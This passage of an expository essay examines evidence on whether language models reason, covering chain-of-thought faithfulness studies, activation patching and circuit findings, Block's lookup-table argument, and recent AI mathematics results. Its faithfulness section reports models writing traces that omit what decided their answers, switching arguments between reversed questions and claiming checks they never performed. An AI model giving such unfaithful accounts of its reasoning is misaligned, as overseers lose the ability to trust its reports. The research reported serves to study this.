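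This is strong evidence that answers to such problems depend on the trace's contents, but weaker evidence that the trace describes the model's computation, because, as He and colleagues note, their theorems do not require a trace to be faithful or even readable. Shuffling the sentences of a finished trace changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, presumably because the model could still find the sentence that stated the answer.

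### Steps that do nothing

An answer can depend on a trace while many of its steps are idle. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured this step by step. They cut a trace off after a given step, asked for the answer, and recorded how probable the model's original answer was under four conditions: with nothing altered (a), with only that step altered (b), with only the earlier steps altered (c) and with both altered (d). The alterations were small changes to numbers. The step's score is

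score = (|a − b| + |c − d|) / 2

If the four probabilities are 0.95, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.20, the score is 0.40 and the step matters a great deal. If they are 0.950, 0.948, 0.300 and 0.296, the score is 0.003, which is below Zhao and colleagues' 0.005 threshold for calling a step decorative. On a standard set of mathematics problems, decorative steps made up nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps barely reduced Nemotron3-Super-120B's accuracy, but deleting high-scoring steps reduced it quickly.

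A step that checks a correct answer should not change it, so the second half of the formula tests whether an intact check corrects the answer when the earlier numbers are wrong. Sometimes it did, and sometimes the model gave the wrong answer despite the check. A harder problem is that a model may correct an altered number without showing the correction, which gives a low score to a step it used.

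Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut reasoning traces off after each sentence, without altering the text before the cut, and asked the model for an answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) had used this method on earlier models. The 2026 study kept only traces that had helped the model. In three reasoning models, working on problems that included logic puzzles, confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence and then hardly moved. One of Google's Gemma models typically reached this point after 13–23% of the trace, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. When a fifth of the numbers before that point were changed, gpt-oss-20b still gave the same answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when a fifth of the numbers after it were changed.

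The two studies differ somewhat on where the useful steps are. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tended to matter more, which may be because late steps often repeat the answer and a model can copy it from them if the earlier steps are wrong. Both studies found that part of the trace affects the answer. Before the jump, models often favored a different answer with some confidence and then abandoned it, which looks more like working out an answer than justifying one already chosen.

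### Reasons that change with the question

A trace can also leave out what decided the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one place is south of another and then the reverse. Asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared their hemispheres and correctly said no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and wrongly said no. Each argument looks acceptable on its own, but together they suggest that a bias towards "no" influenced the answers, which neither trace mentioned.

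The researchers asked each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's tendency on similar questions. By this standard, 13.49% of GPT-4o mini's pairs were unfaithful, compared with 0.37% for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote a reasoning trace. Many of these cases may instead have occurred because a question's wording affects which facts a model recalls. But in a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, the model used the same facts and switched its argument.

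Arcuschin and colleagues also found correct answers with gaps in the argument. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without a reasoning trace, was asked to find every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It found that n = 1 works, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, and then wrote that a careful examination ruled out all larger n. The answer is correct, but the text contains no such examination. Reasoning models skipped steps in this way less often than ordinary models from the same companies.

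These models are now old, and outsiders cannot easily repeat such tests on the best current ones. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish raw traces. For its 2026 proof about the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

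### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati hypothesizes that reasoning models do approximate retrieval, stitching together pieces of solutions they have seen. On this view, as Kambhampati explained to Quanta Magazine, the trace is text that makes the right piece more likely to come next, rather than a record of reasoning. Kambhampati compares this to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the exact words hardly matter. Training on mathematics and code works well because a computer can check which attempts succeeded, so the model can learn what successful steps look like without learning a general method.

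The maze experiments fit this fairly well. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 mazes of limited difficulty. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in the same range but only 16.2% of the hardest ones, and about half of those correct answers came with a valid trace. A model that had learned A* should have lost less accuracy. Another model wrote longer traces for harder mazes of a familiar type (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement), but not for harder mazes of an unfamiliar type (0.02).

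The rotation experiment counts against the idea that the words hardly matter, since filler reduced the models to guessing. It also shows that the hypothesis must include the size of the retrieved pieces. There are 60¹²⁸ sequences of 128 rotations, far too many to have appeared in training, but a model that writes down each orientation needs only 60 × 60 = 3,600 facts, one for each combination of orientation and rotation. It could have memorized them all, and would then have a general method for any sequence even though it retrieved every step.

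If approximate retrieval means reusing large parts of old solutions, a model that relies on it should fail on problems that need new combinations of steps. Continued success on such problems would be evidence against retrieval. So would accuracy that held up on problems much longer than those in training, or answers that changed exactly as logic requires when someone altered a premise or an intermediate result. If the reused pieces can be as small as one application of a rule, these results would not be evidence against retrieval, but retrieval would then be compatible with the claim that the model reasons, at least if reasoning means content-independent computation.

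### Grading the steps

Nwadike and colleagues recommend grading written steps for both validity and faithfulness. A program can often check validity by redoing the arithmetic, running a proof checker or replaying the model's use of tools. They regard marking by a rubric as weaker evidence. Faithfulness can be tested by changing a step that ought to affect the answer and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly. They accept that written steps are often unfaithful, but think researchers should measure and improve their faithfulness rather than ignore them.

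Grading works best on traces without gaps. He et al. argue that a model grading a trace in a single pass can check a step only if it follows quickly from the problem and a few earlier steps. If a step skips a long calculation, the model has to redo the calculation to check it.

Grading a model's written steps can rule out explanations for its success that grading only its answers cannot. Guessing gets half of true-or-false questions right on average. But if a proof takes five steps and only one of ten available rules is right at each step, choosing rules at random produces the whole proof once in 100,000 attempts on average. Counting the rules, the shortcut that BERT learned, can produce the answer "true" but not a proof.

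A valid trace is weaker evidence of reasoning the more often systems that get the answer right without reasoning also write one. On the easier test described earlier, a pass raised the probability that a model reasons from 20% to 27%. Suppose that 80% of the models that pass by reasoning also write a valid trace, against 20% of those that pass without reasoning. The likelihood ratio is then 4, and a valid trace raises the probability to 60%. If the models that don't reason have learned from millions of worked solutions and write valid traces 70% of the time, the ratio is only about 1.14 and the probability rises to 30%. A trace is more useful evidence on a new kind of problem, where there is less to imitate, and more useful still if altering a step changes the answer as it logically should. Arcuschin and colleagues consider traces more useful for discounting a model's output than for certifying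 it, since an invalid step is a good reason to distrust an argument, while a valid trace may omit what actually decided the answer.

Inferring that a model reasons because it writes valid steps is the same fallacy as inferring it from correct answers. Each step is a short answer to a small problem, and the model might have produced it by applying a rule, copying words or consulting a memorized table. How much this matters depends on how reasoning is defined. If reasoning is a search, a model that chooses each valid step based on the previous one and bases its answer on those steps is reasoning, however it produces them. If reasoning requires content-independent computation, the individual steps need testing with varied subject matter, just as whole answers did. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's definition requires a logical rule to operate on sentence-like states, which can be checked only by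 looking inside the network.

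## What has been found inside the networks

Anyone with a copy of a language model can record every number it computes, while psychologists have no such complete record of a person's thinking. Working out what the numbers do is harder. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, often thousands long, for each token in the text, and each layer updates these lists by adding to their values. Attention heads in each layer copy information from one token's list to another's. Researchers look for circuits, the parts of a network that cause a particular behaviour, and try to work out what each part contributes.

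### Reading information out

The easiest method is to train a simple program, called a probe, to predict a fact about the input from the numbers at one layer. Kean and Boix-Adsera did this with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-4-12B while the models judged conditional arguments. From about the middle of each network onward, the probes classified arguments as valid or invalid almost perfectly.

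A good probe shows that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner call such evidence merely correlational. In *COMPASS* (2026), researchers could read from many attention heads whether a model's attempt at a problem was correct, but very few of those heads carried this signal to the output. To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change something inside it and see whether the answer changes.

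### Activation patching

The usual way to do this is activation patching, which inserts activity from one run of a model into another run. Chan and colleagues explain it with two prompts that differ by one letter:

- Clean: "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are"
- Corrupted: "All A are B. All Q are C. Therefore, all A are"

The clean prompt should end with C. In the corrupted prompt, nothing connects the As with C, so the best ending is B, which repeats the first premise. The procedure has four steps:

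1. Run the model on the clean prompt, store the output of every attention head, and record how strongly the model prefers C to B.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the same preference.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one head's output with its stored output from the clean run, and let the rest of the network continue as usual.
4. Repeat the third step for every other head.

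The preference is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two letters, before it turns them into probabilities. Suppose the difference is 2.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after patching a certain head. The patch has then closed this share of the gap:

(0.5 − (−1.0)) / (2.0 − (−1.0)) = 0.5

A head that scores 0.5 matters a great deal, and most heads score about 0.

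Researchers test a candidate circuit in two ways. First, they switch off its heads, usually by replacing each head's output with its average over many prompts. If the model then does worse, the circuit is necessary. Second, they switch off all the other heads instead. If the model does as well as before, the circuit is sufficient.

### How GPT-2 completes a syllogism

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, applied this method to GPT-2 Medium, a base model from 2019 with 345 million weights. They found that the network arrives at C in four stages:

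1. Some early heads find the earlier "all A are" and raise the score of B, the letter that followed it.
2. Other heads detect that B occurs in both premises.
3. One head in layer 11 lowers the score of B.
4. Later heads carry C to the end of the prompt, where the model chooses its next token.

The network first moves towards a wrong answer and then suppresses it. Kim and colleagues call this error correction, and say that human experts reason differently, by systematically applying rules of inference. The suppression closely resembles the name-picking mechanism that Chan and colleagues used to explain how a model can produce both valid and invalid conclusions.

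The circuit was necessary and sufficient for syllogisms made of letters. It also worked with numbers instead of letters, and with "each A is B" instead of "all A are B". With real words, the circuit alone restored much of the model's performance when the premises were true, such as "all men are humans". When they were false, such as "all people are blond", the circuit was still necessary but not sufficient.

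Kim and colleagues suspected that the model's knowledge of the world was interfering, so they tested the effect of changing only the first term of the argument. If all pilots are people and all people are blond, then all pilots are blond, and replacing pilots with plumbers doesn't affect the logic. When the terms were letters, changing the first one altered the model's preference for the right answer by only 0.35% on average. When the terms were words, the preference changed by about 300%, though the size of the change varied widely. The researchers conclude that other attention heads, which encode what the model has learned about the world, contaminate the circuit.

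They also looked for the circuit in all 15 forms of syllogism that are valid in modern logic. There were only four in which the circuit was necessary and sufficient and the model, on average, preferred the right term. This is a poor result, because the test only measures whether the model prefers the right term to the one that both premises share. The conclusion never contains the shared term, so a model that always ruled it out would complete all 15 forms correctly. GPT-2 Medium's accuracy ranged from 84% on its best form to 4% on its worst.

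A more serious objection to calling this circuit reasoning is that a mechanism that rules out the repeated term would presumably also complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with C, which does not follow. When the terms are letters, the circuit seems to perform a content-independent computation, but Shea also requires that such a procedure tend to lead from true premises to true conclusions. This one may do so only because the researchers gave it premises from which a conclusion does follow.

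### A network that learned to follow a chain

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) describes how a small transformer, with 38 million weights, learned a better procedure as it trained on simple computer programs. A program might contain the lines "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j", mixed with irrelevant lines, and end with a query for the value of w. To answer 2, the network has to trace w to j, and j to k. The chains of variables were one to four steps long.

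The network learned in three phases. At first it learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% because it began answering with the digit on the first or second line. This shortcut worked fairly well because the program generator tended to put the start of long chains near the top. Much later, accuracy jumped again and ended above 99.9%.

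A score of 99.9% alone would not show that the network had learned to follow chains, since BERT had achieved similar scores with shortcuts. So Wu and colleagues patched the network. In one program, b is 8, q is b, z is q, and the question is about z. They changed the 8 to another digit, ran the altered program, and inserted the network's activity from that run into the original run, one position at a time. If an insertion made the network answer with the new digit, that position was carrying the value. They found the value first at the 8, then at the "b" in "q = b", then at the "q" in "z = q", and finally at the question. The insertions along the chain would have made no difference to a network that only read the answer from the first line.

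One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reuses a procedure instead of learning each step separately. The network also kept variable names and digits in separate parts of its activity. Swapping only the digit part changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time, and swapping only the name part did so 87% of the time. This is some of the best evidence so far that a transformer can have states with parts, which Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require for bare inferential transitions.

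The network still used its first shortcut, however. Patching showed that when the answer was on the first line, the digit went straight to the end, bypassing the chain. The network used the general procedure only when the shortcut would have given the wrong answer. It therefore uses both a shortcut and a real procedure, on different programs.

The procedure may not extend to much longer chains. Wu and colleagues tested only chains of the same lengths as those in training, and the patching signal was already weaker on the longer ones. The network handles successive steps in successive layers and has only twelve layers, so it would probably fail on a chain of twenty steps.

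### Propositional logic in larger models

*A Implies B* (2024), by researchers at Google and Purdue University, studies models that are hundreds of times larger and were not trained for the task. A typical problem states that A or B implies C, that D implies E, that A and D are true, and that B is false, then asks for the truth value of C. The models had to write a short proof, which should start with the deciding fact, "A is true". The researchers focused on the first token of the proof, because a model must already have found the rule about C and the relevant facts to write "A".

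For the corrupted prompt, the researchers changed the question from C to E, so that the proof should start with D. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, patching identified four families of attention heads. One finds the rule that the question is about, another passes this information to the end of the prompt, a third looks up the facts, and a fourth selects the fact to write down. The circuit had only 13 heads, which still produced 94% of the model's usual preference for the right token when the researchers gave all the other heads their activity from the corrupted prompt. Removing any one of the four families eliminated most of this effect.

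The researchers also tested the description of the first family of heads. They swapped the order of the two rules, which doesn't change the answer, and inserted activity from the swapped prompt. Heads that locate a rule by its position should then attend to the wrong place. The insertion changed the model's preference, and it acted through the heads they had identified as finding the rule.

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and of Mistral, on eleven rules of logic. The models had to answer "true" or "false" immediately. In all four, the facts mattered most in the early layers, the logical expression in the middle layers and the question in the late layers. This order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts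 in the prompt, so it does not simply follow the order of the text. On harder problems, the late layers depended more on going back to the facts.

The evidence is uneven across the four models. Chen and colleagues analysed only the prompts that a model got right in both the clean and the corrupted version. When the facts came first, this was about 75% of prompts for the Qwen3 models but only 35–38% for Llama and Mistral. Random guessing would get both versions right 25% of the time, so some of those successes were probably luck. In the Qwen3 models, switching off the heads with identified roles did far more damage than switching off random heads. In Mistral, switching off random heads also did great damage, and in Llama the roles did not separate cleanly. The order of the stages looks robust, but the evidence that different heads have different roles is convincing only for Qwen3.

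### A verdict or the working behind it

Kean and Boix-Adsera looked for the smallest part of a layer's activity that a model needs to judge an argument. Qwen3-8B represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Two dimensions were enough at layer 22 of 36. In Gemma-4-12B, one dimension was enough at layer 21 of 48.

When the researchers removed only these dimensions, the models' average accuracy on conditional arguments fell from 99% to 51%, while their factual knowledge, memory and arithmetic were unaffected. When they removed everything else at that layer, accuracy on the arguments stayed at 99% and the other abilities fell to chance or below. The results were similar for nonsense words and for phrasings not used in the search. Kean and Boix-Adsera take this as a sign of specialized machinery for logic, similar to a network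 in the human brain.

These dimensions may store the network's verdict on validity without computing it. A single dimension can record whether an argument is valid, but it can hardly hold the premises and the steps that lead to the verdict. The dimensions also appear at about the depth where probes can first detect validity. Removing them would ruin the network's answers even if it worked out validity elsewhere, just as wiping a calculator's display would ruin its answers although the display does no arithmetic.

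A control experiment on Qwen3-8B found that, in the last layer measured, the supposed logic dimensions controlled only the choice between writing "1" and "2". Removing them ruined the model's answers to general-knowledge questions with options 1 and 2, but not to the same questions with options A and B. At layer 22, removing the dimensions did not affect answers to the questions with options 1 and 2, so the dimensions there are related to validity. However, the method does not explain how the earlier layers compute validity. Removing these dimensions affected performance on multi-step problems like those in PrOntoQA, as did keeping only them, which suggests that longer deductions use them but also need something more.

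### From a circuit to reasoning

Patching finds whatever causes the right answers on a test, so a circuit is only as informative as the test used to find it. In Kean and Boix-Adsera's first version of their multi-step problems, a program could get all 800 items right by answering "true" whenever the queried word appeared in the premises. Qwen3-8B scored 99.8% on that version and 73.6% on the corrected one. If the researchers had used the first version to search for a deduction circuit, they might have found a circuit that detects whether the queried word appears in the premises.

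Results from small networks may also be a poor guide to large ones. *A Implies B* trained transformers with only three layers on its logic problems. These were almost always right, but they blended the steps together and had partly worked out the answer by the second layer. The large models kept the steps separate and did little until they reached the question. The large models also differed from one another. Gemma-2-27B had heads that responded to the words "and" and "or". The paper did not find these in the 9B version, but it had tested that version only on problems with "or". Kim and colleagues found a similar suppression circuit in several models with more than about 400 million weights, but not in the smallest ones. Qwen2.5 models suppressed the repeated term at a different point in the text. Wu and colleagues' network shows that a transformer can learn to follow a chain of variables,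 but it does not show whether commercial chatbots do so.

Most studies of reasoning circuits use base models, and Chan and colleagues argue against assuming that the same circuits operate after post-training. Post-training rewards correct answers, and a model may learn to produce them through a different mechanism. Kim and colleagues found nearly identical activity in a version of GPT-2 Medium trained further on argumentative texts, but that training is much milder than turning a base model into an assistant. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by studying post-trained models directly, though their work does not show whether the stages they found existed before post-training.

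Nearly all of this work also concerns answers that a model gives at once, while the best models now write a reasoning trace first. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) reports that switching off three attention heads in Gemma-4-26B, a model that also handles images, reduced its direct answers to chance on problems about visual relations. The same damaged model got every problem right when it wrote out its steps, so the heads it needed for direct answers were unnecessary when it worked step by step.

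A network can also contain an abstract mechanism that contributes little to its answers. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave people and 46 models everyday problems, such as where a painting north of Ali is in relation to Ali after Ali turns around (still north). They then used patching to sort the heads of Gemma-4-12B. Some heads responded when "north" became "south", which changes the answer, and others when the painting became a mountain, which does not. Switching off the heads that responded to irrelevant content reduced the model's accuracy more than switching off those that responded to the relation, and it made the model's pattern of errors less like people's. Everyday problems often depend on their subject matter, so this is weak evidence about deduction. But someone who had found only the heads that responded to the relation might have concluded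 that the model relied on them.

Researchers' names for parts of a circuit need the same caution as the name "reasoning model". Researchers use "fact-processing head" and "decision head" to summarize patching results and where each head gets its information. If we replaced the names with code numbers, as Drew McDermott advised for programs, the finding would be that some heads copy information from the position of the relevant rule and others raise the score of one letter. That is a real discovery about the network, and whether it amounts to reasoning depends on how reasoning is defined.

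If reasoning means content-independent computation, the network Wu and colleagues trained qualifies for chains of up to four steps, at least where the shortcut doesn't apply. The circuits for propositional logic might qualify too, but the researchers found them using single letters, and Kim and colleagues' results with real words are a reason not to assume the circuits would work the same way on ordinary sentences. If reasoning means search, these studies provide little evidence about it, because they examined answers that a network gives in one pass. Boghossian's Taking Condition is even harder to test, because nobody knows what taking premises to support a conclusion would look like inside a network.

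### Whether this escapes the original objection

Finding heads that locate the rule, the facts and the answer does not prove that a model reasons, even if every model that reasons would have such heads. Inferring that it does affirms the consequent, as does the argument from test scores.

The evidence is much stronger than a score, though, because researchers change the supposed cause and observe what happens to the answer. Such an experiment can also distinguish between explanations that predict the same answers. When a program has the answer on its first line, reading that line and following the chain give the same digit, so the answers alone could not show which method Wu and colleagues' network used. Patching showed that it read the line. A shortcut is much less likely to produce the right pattern of patching results than to produce right answers, so the patching results have a higher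 likelihood ratio in Bayes' theorem.

Even with the patching results, a different description of the same heads might fit equally well, and the thirteen heads leave 6% of the effect unexplained. These doubts are modest for a small network. Whether passing the value along the chain counts as reasoning depends on how reasoning is defined, and more data would not settle that.

Patching requires a model's weights, which the companies behind the leading models do not release. Studdiford and Lupyan could not inspect the most accurate models they tested, whose errors also least resembled people's. Outside the companies, the case that the strongest models reason must therefore still rest on what the models write and the difficulty of the problems they solve.

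## Whether success on harder problems is stronger evidence

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold a conversation without thinking. Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which at least one side's remarks make sense, and store the list in the machine. When someone types sentence A, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that begins with A and types its next sentence, B. If the person replies with C, the machine picks a stored conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence.

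Block's machine would reply sensibly to anything by looking up stored replies, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, that would only be because a programmer had thought of the pun and stored it. Block concludes that no pattern of behaviour guarantees intelligence, because it also matters how a system produces the behaviour. Block uses "intelligence" to mean something like the possession of thought or reason, so the conclusion covers deduction too. Block excludes only certain processes, such as looking up the replies, and thinks that Martians with minds quite different from ours could be intelligent.

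In another of Block's examples, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with white against one and black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves in the game against the other. Someone who saw only the moves would think Jones was a genius. Similarly, a model can appear to reason well when it reproduces a proof from its training data.

### How large the table would be

Nobody could build Block's machine, because its list of conversations would be too long. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, strings of 20 words, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but excluding them doesn't shorten the list enough. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that only 10¹⁵ of these make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, the list still needs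 (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, entries.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. That is a good reply to people who define intelligence as the ability to converse sensibly, since one imaginable counterexample refutes a definition, but a poor one to people who treat sensible conversation as evidence of intelligence. A real system cannot have passed a test by a method that cannot physically exist, so the imaginary machine does not make success without reasoning more probable.

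In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Stuart Shieber (2007) grants Block's logical point and then adds arguments from statistics and physics. The statistical argument supports inferring a general ability from a sample of answers. If you throw darts at random at a board that is partly red, the share that lands on red estimates how much of the board is red. Likewise, if a judge picks questions at random, the share that a system answers sensibly estimates how it would do on questions nobody asked. Suppose that having the ability means answering at least half of all possible questions sensibly, and that passing the test means doing so for at least 75% of k random ones. A system without the ability then passes with a probability below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

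The physics concerns storage. A machine that looks up its answers needs an entry for every question it can answer, and the number of possible questions grows exponentially with their length. English carries about five bits of information per word, so there are roughly 2⁵ⁿ different texts of n words. Even at one bit per entry, a store of S bits runs out when the questions reach about

n = log₂(S) / 5

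words. The table applies this formula to several sizes of universe that Shieber considers and, for comparison, to a hypothetical language model.

| Store | Bits | Words before it runs out | Time to say them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model with a trillion 16-bit weights | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 9 | 3 seconds |
| The universe, by a limit from the physics of gravity | 10¹²⁰ | 80 | 24 seconds |
| The universe, by a cruder and more generous estimate | 10²⁰⁰ | 133 | 40 seconds |
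| A universe that holds 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more than that | 10¹²⁰⁰ | 800 | 4 minutes |

A judge could expose a lookup machine the size of the universe in under a minute. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) explains that Shieber later reduced this limit to a few seconds. A lookup table the size of a large language model would run out after nine words, so no language model can be Block's lookup machine. Millière and Buckner reach the same conclusion from experiments that found that models produce text absent from their training data and can memorize only a limited amount.

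Shieber claims only that Block's machine is no reason to deny that passing the Turing test proves intelligence. His calculation assumes that every question needs its own entry, which is often false. One SemEval team's table of 24 valid syllogisms works for any subject matter, and counting rules, as BERT does, takes hardly any storage. Block also mentions a smaller machine that combines a few stored conversations with tricks such as responding to keywords. The computer scientist Drew McDermott insists in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) that the table has to be exhaustive and cannot rely on vaguely imagined tricks. Shieber's calculation rules out an exhaustive table but not tricks, which need little storage. To rule those out, a tester has to set problems on which they fail.

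### Whether harder tasks leave only reasoners

Success on harder problems might be stronger evidence that a language model reasons. In a discussion of neural networks as models of the brain, Cao and Yamins (2024) argued that hard tasks restrict how a system can work. Yamins and Nayebi summarize this idea, called the contravariance principle, in *Contravariance Theory* (2026). The harder a task is, the fewer networks of a given size can do it, and so the more likely any two that can do it are alike in important ways. For example, many different networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background, but far fewer could recognize a thousand kinds of object in photographs.

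Appealing to the difficulty of a task is one way to answer the argument from multiple realizability. Guest and Martin's two clocks keep the same time with different mechanisms, but keeping time is fairly easy. Cao and Yamins would expect less variety in the mechanisms of systems that do something very difficult.

Part of the principle is true by definition. Cao and Yamins call task A harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B, so A cannot have more solutions than B. But the argument from success requires most of the mechanisms that could succeed to be ones that reason, and a short list of mechanisms doesn't guarantee that. Of the 660 systems that passed the easier test earlier, 180 were reasoners, or 27%. If a harder test halves both groups, 90 reasoners and 240 others pass, and the share of reasoners is still 27%. If 90 reasoners and only five others pass, the share is 95%.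 Success on a harder test is therefore stronger evidence of reasoning only if the added difficulty eliminates a larger share of the other systems than of the reasoners. Making a problem longer may not do this, because it may eliminate every system that makes occasional slips, whether or not the system reasons.

Chess shows that a task can be very hard without requiring a system to think like a human expert. According to Quanta Magazine, people in the 1990s found it hard to imagine that brute-force search could beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM's computer Deep Blue did so in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second. Few mechanisms can beat a world champion, but the strongest ones search far more positions than any person could.

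Success on a very hard task can even show that a system isn't using the human method. No person can multiply two 100-digit numbers in a second, so a system that does must be using a different method. It may still be reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as search, and by that definition a chess program reasons. If it tries every possible defence and finds that checkmate is unavoidable, it has in effect proved this. Success on extremely hard tasks may therefore be good evidence of reasoning in that sense, but evidence against reasoning as people do it.

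Yamins and Nayebi have turned part of the contravariance principle into theorems. One of them concerns two networks with similar layered designs whose activity already matches loosely, meaning that a simple linear formula converts one network's activity into the other's at two neighbouring layers. The theorem gives the least possible share of individual units in the first network's layer that have a counterpart in the second:

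share of matching units ≥ m / d

Here m is the smallest number of units that any network of this design must use in that layer to do the task, and d is the number of units the layer has. If the task requires 90 units and the layer has 100, at least 90% of them match. If the layer has 1,000 units, only 9% are guaranteed to match. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that, for two suitably minimal networks on a hard enough task, a loose match at the last layer implies a match at all the earlier ones.

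Cao and Yamins conclude that it is probably inevitable for networks and brains to arrive at similar solutions. The theorems support this well for networks with no capacity to spare. They give much less reason to expect similar solutions in a person and a language model, which has an enormous number of units and may use them wastefully, and no reason to expect them in a person and Deep Blue, which is not that kind of network. Cao and Yamins also expect systems with different resources to find different solutions, and a language model can remember far more text than any person.

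### Three results from 2026

The hardest problems that AI has solved are in mathematics. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine reports that the model did so in one shot.

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the manuscripts fall into 372 groups of results, and OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems.

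On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

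These results rule out some rival explanations that the tests of deduction left open. A model cannot have memorized a solution that nobody had written. Mathematicians could not have overlooked a published proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so memorization is certainly ruled out there. It is a little less certain for the more obscure of the 4,000 problems, since someone may have solved one in a paper that few people read.

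Luck can't plausibly explain these proofs either. Anyone can guess whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and have an even chance of being right, but a proof requires a long series of correct choices. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, with ten plausible options at each, which makes 10¹⁰⁰ candidates. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most of the October results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. A program that tested a billion candidates a second for three hours would get through about 10¹³, enough to try every proof of 13 steps. Whatever found these proofs must therefore have been very good at ignoring bad options. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research whom Block quotes, thought that averting this explosion of possibilities was the task of intelligence.

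Shortcuts such as counting rules fail here too, since they yield a verdict but no proof.

### Why the number of attempts matters

A solved problem is weaker evidence of reasoning if it was picked from thousands of attempts. Suppose a method that does not count as reasoning solves one in every 1,000 open problems. Someone who tried it on 4,000 problems would expect about four successes, and the probability of at least one would be 98%. If a company announced one of these successes without reporting the failures, the announcement would provide almost no evidence of reasoning.

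The October release is more informative than a single success because OpenAI gave the total number of problems. To match it, the imagined method would need to succeed on about 9% of the problems, not 0.1%. The 9% overstates the rate of full solutions, since the 372 groups include partial progress. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, also notes OpenAI's caution that results without a formal proof may contain mistakes. But the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, found that about 45% of the papers, more than 300, came with proof code that a computer can check. That is far too many to attribute to a method that succeeds once in 1,000 tries.

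If a model proved the Riemann hypothesis, it would be hard to know how many attempts had failed first, because people seldom announce failures. We could still rule out blind luck, which would not produce such a proof in any feasible number of runs. But the number of attempts would matter if the rival explanation were a method with a small but real chance of success each time.

Difficulty also affects how much evidence a failure provides. Mathematicians reason, but they have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, so a model's failure to prove it would be practically no evidence that the model did not reason. The strength of the evidence from a success depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how often systems that reason and the non-reasoning alternatives succeed. Suppose a system that reasons has one chance in 1,000 of finding the proof. If the best non-reasoning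 alternative has one chance in a million, a success raises a 20% probability of reasoning to 99.6%. If that alternative has one chance in 2,000, the same success raises it only to 33%. The problem is equally hard for the system that reasons in both cases, so we can't tell from its fame or age which figure for the alternative is closer.

### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean certifies that a proof is correct, but the certificate would be the same if Alpöge had written every line by hand or if Claude had discarded a million failed versions first. The length of a proof doesn't show how it was found either. Alpöge's original ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and within a week there was a version of 76,000 lines, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed. At least three rival explanations for the success remain.

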